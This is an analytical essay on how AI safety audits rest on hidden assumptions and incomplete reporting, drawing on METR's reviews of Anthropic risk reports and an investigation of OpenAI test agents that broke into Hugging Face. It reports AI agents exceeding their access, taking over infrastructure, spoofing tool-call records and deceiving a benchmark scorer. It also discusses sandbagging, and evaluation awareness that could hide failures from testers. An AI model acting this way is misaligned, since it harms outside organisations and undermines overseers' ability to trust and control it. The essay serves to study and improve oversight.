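The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a way to estimate how often a model will fail without running so many trials. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for method. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve an estimator that calculates the failure rate. They could then estimate the rate of a catastrophic behaviour without having seen an example of it. Several necessary parts of the method don't exist yet. The estimator would also need a description of the inputs the model will receive, so an auditor who left the other languages out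 of that description could still get the wrong answer.

### Assumptions that recur

#### The tested version is the one in use

Auditors test one combination of model, filters and settings, and readers then apply the results to another. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the tests ran without the cyber safeguards used on its general-release models, and with internet access deliberately switched on. It would be unreasonable to conclude that the model takes such actions in 21% of ordinary customers' sessions.

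Wrongly assuming that safeguards are on is more dangerous than wrongly assuming that they are off. An auditor may test a model with its safeguards on while the company's own staff use it without them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." If so, a test of the public product is poor evidence about the version used inside the company.

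Asking the company may not be enough to verify an assumption. According to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone who assumed during those months that the classifier gave full protection was wrong, and Anthropic would have sincerely confirmed the assumption. An auditor can instead check that the model files match and send some known bad requests to the live product.

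#### The testers drew out the model's full ability

A model can score below its real ability if testers give it poor tools or too few attempts, or if it deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tasks.

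METR reasonably concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. But an official who shortens this to "METR found that Mythos 5 can't automate research" assumes that 38 tasks showed everything the model could do.

The assumption matters more when the auditor runs few tests of its own. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with a small amount of its own testing over 10 business days. The assessment therefore depends on whether *Anthropic* drew out the model's full ability in those benchmarks.

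Tests also become less informative as models improve. If a model scores 98% on the hardest test available, its true ability could be slightly above the level of the test or far above it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The August commentary notes that models had already reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

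#### The tests resemble real use

Evaluators can be wrong even about how their own tests are set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cyber tests, all built by one evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

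These incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. The runs don't show whether a model that attacks a company it believes is imaginary would also attack one it believed was real. They do show that a developer should not assume its test environment is sealed just because the designer intended it to be.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats how closely tests resemble real use as a separate problem. Besides fixed tests, it lists monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Several methods are better than one as long as their weaknesses differ, but a simulated deployment and a fixed test could both leave out the same 5% of users.

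#### The model behaves the same when it recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Anthropic measures it with an investigator who uses tools for reading the model's internals, and a judge who scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that reached 6:

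| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The scores don't show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little to no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, or break a rule because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

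The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on which tests the model recognises. If it would never fail a test it recognised, and recognises 43% of the 300 at random, 171 trials still count and the upper bound rises only from 1% to about 1.7%. But recognition is probably not random. A scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet. If the model recognises exactly the tests where it would otherwise have misbehaved, the auditor could run 10,000 tests without seeing a failure.

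An auditor with white-box access could look for the internal signal that accompanies a model's awareness of being tested, weaken it, and rerun the tests. If the model behaves the same, it is much more reasonable to assume that its behaviour in tests is typical of its behaviour in use. Without a comparison like this, an auditor who finds such awareness in 43% of transcripts shouldn't present good behaviour in tests as typical.

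#### Sound components make a sound system

Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of failure in the connections between parts. Boeing deployed an update to the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. Measures for responsible AI have a similar gap in coverage. Rismani and others, whom Davis and colleagues cite, found that over 57.3% of these measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

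An auditor could easily make this mistake with the hiring tool. Suppose the scoring software passes 45% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.89. The employer then uses a second program that drops applicants who can't attend an evening interview, and it passes 90% of the remaining men and 80% of the remaining women, again a ratio of 0.89. Two auditors, each examining one program, could truthfully report that it meets the 0.8 minimum. But 40.5% of men and 32% of women pass both, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.79 and the employer breaks the rule.

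Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when someone assesses part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and treats the result as enough to judge the whole. For a frontier developer, the whole includes its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

#### Finding nothing means there is nothing to find

Anthropic's search for the cyber incidents is a good test of this assumption because Anthropic later found an incident it had missed. In July 2026, it identified three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It used an AI agent to help with the search and overlooked a set of transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across that set and found a fourth incident.

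Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The second result is much more convincing because the search covered more and found all four known cases again. However, a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four cases came from tests with the same fault, so an unrelated incident might look different and be harder to spot. The reviewer was also Claude, so it might share a blind spot with the Claude models under review.

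#### The report covers every route to harm

An auditor can correctly assess every route to harm it considers and still overlook another. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a model substantially speeding up AI research before it can fully automate it. If such a speed-up could also lead to catastrophe, evidence that the model cannot fully automate research does not show that the risk is very low.

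METR also thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on revealed little about overall risk because it was too small and its questions were badly framed and not detailed enough. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. The lack of reports is a null result, but it is fairly strong evidence because many people were using the model and at least some would have wanted to announce that it had automated a field.

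#### The conclusion holds after an update

Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. METR published its review of the misalignment part on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff. By then, Anthropic had already issued a system card (a technical and safety report) for a new model, Mythos 5.1. An official who applied the review to Mythos 5.1 that day would have been assuming that the change of model didn't matter.

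Auditors can sometimes justify extending a conclusion to models that were not assessed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a case in which Anthropic applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope. Readers can at least check whether a new model falls within that scope.

The documents that auditors review can also change. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It promised an updated review if the public version included further changes that materially affected its opinions.

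### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The company's previous report had called the risk "very low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of Anthropic's argument.

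Anthropic built the argument from eight claims. The table groups six of them and matches them with METR's overall judgements.

| Anthropic's claims | METR's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) | Limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low |
| Known misalignment does little expected harm; unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, or does little expected harm if it appears only in certain contexts | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
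| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm | Safeguards are not the main reason, and monitoring looks weaker than the public evidence suggests |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and that the risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

#### Why limited capability was enough

For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a model must be capable of causing one, be misaligned, and get past the safeguards. A reviewer who is confident that the model isn't capable enough can agree that the risk is low without trusting the other two barriers. The agreement then says little about the next model, as some invented numbers show:

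| | Developer's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that such a model is misaligned | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| Risk if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough | 0.25% | 7.5% |

The developer and the reviewer would both call today's risk low. If the next model is much more capable, the developer will still call the risk low, while the reviewer will probably want to stop the release. An official who knows only that the two agreed in July would not expect them to disagree.

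Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because if Anthropic would probably have written "low" whether the risk was low or high, its report is weak evidence that the risk is low.

#### Whether METR's own premise holds

The premise test applies to reviewers too. METR's agreement depended on the premise that the models were not much more capable than they seemed. METR had been unable in June to put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, but that model had made errors that would hinder a long and careful plan, so the premise was reasonable for the models of July 2026.

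This premise should be tested again before anyone relies on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. For that review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. They therefore had to take Anthropic's account of its tests and monitoring largely on trust.

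METR's reviews in May, October and November all agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk. But in May METR found the evidence inadequate, and in October it doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who sees only the conclusions might mistake the reviews for three endorsements of Anthropic's methods.

#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's feedback before publication, METR made minor changes to wording and methodology but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had also conceded some of the same weaknesses in its own report, which lists as limitations that models' covert capabilities might be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than Anthropic believes, that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment might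 be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much these weaknesses should lower a reader's confidence.

### Conditions, expiry dates and defeaters

The simplest remedy is to turn each important premise into a *validity condition*, a stated fact that must remain true for the conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues want such conditions on findings as well as on certificates, and would have a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For a frontier developer, the conditions might look like this:

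| Premise | Condition | What ends the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version is the one in use | A named model version and filter settings | New training, or a weaker filter |
| The model can't carry out a long cyberattack | A score below 60% on a named test | A higher score, or the expiry date |
| Monitoring covers internal use | Coverage of at least 99% of sessions | Lower coverage for more than a day |
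| No serious incident has occurred | A search of all logs every month | A confirmed incident |

Under the EU rules, a notified body must find that a system no longer meets the requirements before it withdraws a certificate. With automatic expiry, the developer has to show that the audit's conclusion still holds, and nobody has to prove that the system has become unsafe.

Developers could fairly object that they change their products every week and that auditors can't write a new report each time. Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different frequencies. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change in a day. The conditions for cancelling a safety finding also need thresholds, so that minor changes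 such as a new font don't meet them.

If a condition sets a threshold on a test score and the test has saturated, the condition will seem to hold however capable the model becomes, because the score can't rise much further. Reports that rely on limited capability therefore need an expiry date as well.

The auditor can work out the expiry date from the safety margin. METR originally found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months. If an auditor thinks the danger begins at tasks four times as long as those the current model can complete, the margin will last two doublings, which is 14 months at that rate, or eight months if the doubling time has fallen to four. An expiry date after four to six months would leave some room for error in both estimates.

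#### Arguments that list their own defeaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with each claim linked to its evidence. A good safety case also lists *defeaters*, the facts that would make a claim fail. Anthropic's eight claims and four limitations come close to this form, so the premise test is much easier to apply to them.

For example, Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely with four lines of argument. Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely", as does the alignment assessment of the current ones. Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it "somewhat unlikely", and so does an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and that "unlikely" evidence alone would bring this down to 20% and "somewhat unlikely" evidence to 40%. If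 the four lines are independent, the reader multiplies the odds:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36, or a probability of about 2.7%

But earlier models may have seemed aligned only because they too recognised their tests. If evaluation awareness would undermine both "unlikely" lines, the reader should perhaps count them as one, which makes the odds 1/9 and the probability 10%. The numbers are invented, but the reader could not have found the shared weakness if Anthropic had given only its overall rating.

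Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this kind of structure is what the field most needs. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them in many ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible.

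A neat diagram can make vague claims look more precise than they are, which is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof. It is a weaker reason not to list defeaters, since an investigator needs to know what observation would count against a claim before looking for it. A regulator could require both a safety case and a list of defeaters, and refuse to rely on any claim for which the developer can't name an observation that would change its mind.

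## Incomplete reporting

A reader can test an auditor's assumptions only if the report reveals them. An audit report is *incomplete* for a particular decision if it leaves out something that could change that decision.

Whether a report is complete therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool examined only the scoring software, and says so. The report may be complete for a city official who wants to know whether the software meets the 0.8 limit, but not for a lawyer who wants to know whether the employer's interviews are fair. Length matters much less, since an auditor can safely omit 300 pages of routine logs but not the one sentence disclosing that the employer held back 150 applications.

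### Six kinds of omission

| Omission | Example | What a reader may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The auditor examined the scores but not the interviews, and says so | The whole hiring process is fair |
| Undisclosed limitation | The employer withheld some applications, and the auditor doesn't mention it | The auditor saw every application |
| Missing methods | The auditor gives a ratio of 0.89 without explaining how to count people who withdrew | Any auditor would get 0.89 |
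| Omitted adverse finding | The auditor also found a large gap by age, but left it out | The auditor found no large gap |
| Redaction | The vendor blacks out a paragraph about a failed test | The paragraph contained only trade secrets |
| Overstated summary | The vendor's press release calls the tool "free of bias" | The auditor reached that conclusion |

An auditor who openly describes a narrow scope has done nothing dishonest, and the reader can commission another audit to cover the rest. The other omissions are harder to deal with because the reader may not know that anything is missing.

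An audit report that omits its methods can hide a failing result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied, and the tool selected 45 men and 40 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.89. If 20 of the men withdrew before the tool scored them, an auditor could reasonably leave them out. The men's selection rate is then 45 out of 80, or 56%, and the ratio falls to 0.71. Both calculations are accurate, but the employer passes only if the auditor counts the men who withdrew.

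Omitting adverse findings can make a good test too weak to justify approval. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems were unsafe, and an auditor who caught 80% of the unsafe ones reduced their share to 2.3% among systems that passed. Suppose each company instead commissions five such tests with independent errors and publishes only passing results. An unsafe system now has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe one is almost certain to. About 6.9% of the systems with a published pass are then unsafe, even if every published report is accurate. That is above the 4.8% at which the official should refuse approval.

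### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found one another through Artifactory, an internal service for installing software, and used it as a message board. Some then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

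OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate part of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

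#### The agreed questions

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

Six of these resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. It was worth asking because the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

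However, the agreement left out three subjects on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation should establish which safeguards were active. An official deciding whether OpenAI can safely run such tests again would mainly need to know about the safeguards.

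In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who argued that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited a plane crash investigation in this way. The comparison is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but the investigators stated the limits clearly, so a careful reader won't mistake their report for a verdict on OpenAI's security.

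#### How the evidence changed the findings

The investigation also shows how much a report can miss when the auditee selects the evidence. By early August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

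OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, though a result of 93 in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 87%. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' isolated working environments, called containers, reset, and some transcripts seem to end too early.

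With the fuller set, the investigators learned that agents had *spoofed* some of their tool calls. A spoofed transcript shows a false result, or shows one command when the computer actually ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained spoofing, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. If they had published the version they submitted on 7 August, it would have left out that agents had falsified some of the evidence.

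#### What the investigators could establish

| Subject | Finding | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | How training produced the behaviour |
| Motive | Agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it | Whether they would have caused worse harm for the same purpose |
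| Concealment | Agents worked hard to deceive the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive humans | Whether subtler deception went unnoticed |
| Warnings | In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did | Whether the search missed any |
| End of the attack | Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July | Why they stopped |

According to the finding about motive, the agents had worked out how to generate the benchmark's answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would check *how* they got them. Press accounts had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The difference matters for approval decisions because an agent that tries to deceive its examiners is more worrying than one that copies answers.

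The last row of the table also matters. If OpenAI stopped the agents because it noticed a problem, its controls deserve some credit. If the agents stopped because their runs happened to end, the attack might have continued much longer on a different schedule. The investigators don't know which explanation is right.

The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it ruled out some useful experiments, such as giving the model the same tasks without the impossible ones to see whether it still tried to cheat. The investigators' answer about ExploitGym's role therefore depends on what agents wrote at the time.

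The amount of evidence was another limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected them. They also say they lacked time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches they ran across all the transcripts.

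The agreed end date made some of the evidence from the agreed period less reliable. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. But OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have edited or deleted earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering was unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those later days to check.

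#### What OpenAI's account adds

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, and it covers much of what the investigators couldn't examine:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin to find and answer one another's notes in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test, but advise that stopping the test is not required |
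| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Agents take control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which sets off another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

Someone who read only the outside report would see a sudden and strange failure by a group of AI agents. The timeline also shows a management failure, since OpenAI had several warnings and restarted the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board's significance, but concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

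These admissions are fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that make it look careless. Its favourable claims need more support. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT. If this applied to the agents on the message board, about 58% of which joined the attack, a hundredfold drop would leave about 0.6%, or seven agents out of 1,200. That would be a great improvement, but seven could still be too many, because a single agent found how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data and the others then copied it. A reader would also need to know whether the drop is typical or the best result among several tests.

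The outside investigators didn't check any of this. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers, so its work was closer to consultancy than to a third-party audit.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators say the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the intended flaw, so OpenAI probably didn't tell the agents to cheat. But another laboratory would need the exact wording to find out whether a small change to it would make its own agents behave better.

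#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It used this right to limit direct quotations of the agents' private reasoning to 30, although the investigators' confidential version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

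A redaction matters if the missing information could change a reader's decision. The investigators calculated that container resets had destroyed 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They believed the real loss was 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the lower estimate. This redaction makes little difference to most decisions because even a 7.5% loss wouldn't overturn the main findings.

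The investigators state on the report's first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is very useful, but it covers only the questions they were allowed to investigate, so it doesn't show that OpenAI disclosed everything important about the incident.

Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI commented on drafts four times, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing an audit's conclusions. Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to justify on this basis, because they can alter what a reader remembers even if every fact stays the same.

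METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. This unusually frank disclosure deserves credit, but officials should still treat the report's milder judgements with some caution.

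The terms were better than in an earlier METR review for OpenAI. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether criminals could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous uses, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. This power lets a company block publication entirely, whereas a right to redact only lets it remove parts of the text.

### HireVue's audit and its publicity

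HireVue's public summary of an audit is an older example of a company claiming more than its auditor had examined. In January 2021, the hiring-software company publicised an audit by ORCAA and presented it as evidence that its assessments were fair. At about the same time, it announced that it had stopped using facial analysis, the most controversial part of its product.

ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued that the audit didn't show that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. It had not covered facial analysis or the assessments that predict how well an employee will perform, the parts critics had objected to most.

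The scope was reasonable for a small audit, and an employer that used only those ready-made assessments might have learned something from it. The problem was that HireVue described the result to the public in more general terms. It also required readers to accept its conditions before downloading the report, so most people probably saw only the publicity.

An auditor can prevent much of this with a contract. The auditor could write a 200-word summary that includes the exclusions, and require the client to print it in full whenever the client mentions the audit. The contract should also let the auditor publicly correct a misleading press release. Without that right, objecting may breach a confidentiality agreement, so the auditor may keep quiet and seem to agree.

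### Audits of very large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on reporting. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Kahn reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so these audits will also cover a major AI product.

Several of the audited duties concern recommender algorithms, which decide what each user sees. A platform must explain in plain language the main factors behind its recommendations and offer at least one version of them that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks its algorithms create, such as the spread of illegal content.

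For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is *positive*, *positive with comments* or *negative*. *Positive with comments* means that the platform complies, but the auditor recommends minor improvements or has remarks about the benchmark the platform used. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 40 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 30. An official should therefore read the separate conclusions and treat the overall opinion as little more than a sign that something may be wrong.

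An auditor may also be unable to judge whether a platform met a duty, for example because the platform didn't provide the necessary data. Article 37 then requires the auditor to explain the circumstances and reasons. This rule is better than those for the compliance audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, which don't expressly require the auditor to report such limits.

Conclusions about the same duty may not be comparable, because the Act often doesn't say how to measure compliance. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses, and these may differ between platforms. Suppose two video platforms each publish a page that lists five factors behind their recommendations. One auditor confirms that the page exists and is easy to read, and gives a positive conclusion. The other tests how different factors change the recommendations in a test account, finds that the most influential one,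 how long a user watches each video, isn't listed, and gives a negative conclusion. The platform that failed may be no less open than the one that passed, but readers can notice this only if both auditors publish their benchmarks and tests.

The duty to reduce systemic risks is even harder to audit, because the auditor must judge whether the platform's measures are adequate as well as whether it complied, and the platform's own benchmark may allow a lot of harm. If the auditor reports only "positive", the reader can't tell whether the conclusion is about the paperwork or the algorithm.

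### Audit cards

One remedy for missing context is the *audit card*, a standard form that Leon Staufer and co-authors proposed in 2025 after reviewing the literature, interviewing people in the field and analysing governance frameworks. Auditors would use it to record and justify six features of an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues, who cite the proposal, note that the card includes the level and type of access.

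Staufer and co-authors compared existing evaluation reports with their list and found that most omitted important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks they examined also gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good test of the form because its authors disclosed so much:

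| Feature on the card | What the investigators disclosed |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Three names and employers, no payment, free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | Seven questions, the dates, and a list of excluded subjects |
| Methods | Samples, searches and known errors, with some details redacted |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers, but no queries to the main model |
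| Integrity of the process | OpenAI's right to redact, its comments on drafts, and the pressure to keep good relations |
| Review | OpenAI repeated the check for missing transcripts and confirmed a sample of 20 timestamps |

The card would show excellent results in every row except the last, because the auditee was the reviewer. An official still couldn't use it to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards work, because the investigators weren't asked to assess that. A form like this makes omissions easier to see but doesn't supply the missing evidence, so regulators should use it to reject unsuitable reports, not as a score that companies can maximise.

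A required form can also encourage vague answers. An auditor could write "managed appropriately" under "conflicts of interest" and the form would still be complete. Specific questions would help, such as how much money the auditor received from the company in the last three years and what the auditor asked to see but wasn't shown.

### The case for redaction

There are good reasons to let companies remove some information from public reports. A full account of the breach might help criminals copy the attack or competitors copy OpenAI's training methods. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then pass the test without being any safer. Transcripts may contain passwords or personal information belonging to people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues also argue that many safety details need expert interpretation, so publishing everything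 wouldn't by itself give most readers a sound basis for trust.

Letting a company redact an audit report can also give auditors access to more evidence. OpenAI let three outsiders read the unredacted reasoning of its agents, invited them back twice and raised the limits on how fast they could analyse data. It might have refused if it had expected everything to be published. A redacted report based on deep access can be much more informative than an unredacted one by someone who saw only the finished product.

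The main argument against redaction is that companies have an interest in hiding bad news, and readers can't tell whether a passage was removed for that reason or to protect a secret. Suppose 100 reports each have one sensitive passage, and 10 of those passages contain a serious finding. Companies redact 8 of the 10 serious passages to avoid embarrassment and 18 of the 90 harmless ones to protect real secrets. A reader who sees a redaction should then raise their estimate of the chance of a serious finding from 10% to about 31% (8 out of 26). This suspicion is unfair to the 18 honest companies, which would benefit from a way to prove that they removed only secrets.

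The auditor can provide that proof by stating whether the redactions affect the conclusions, as the investigators did for the breach. The contract should protect this statement from redaction. The auditor should also describe each removed passage in general terms, such as "OpenAI removed the reasons for this estimate", which is much more useful than leaving a blank space.

A better solution is to give officials a fuller version than the public receives. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The Digital Services Act already lets a platform remove confidential information from the public version, but the platform must send the complete report to the Commission and the national coordinator and explain the removals. In the United States, an adequacy assessor under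 the FRONTIER Act would send its report directly to the government, while Illinois officials have no right to an unredacted copy.

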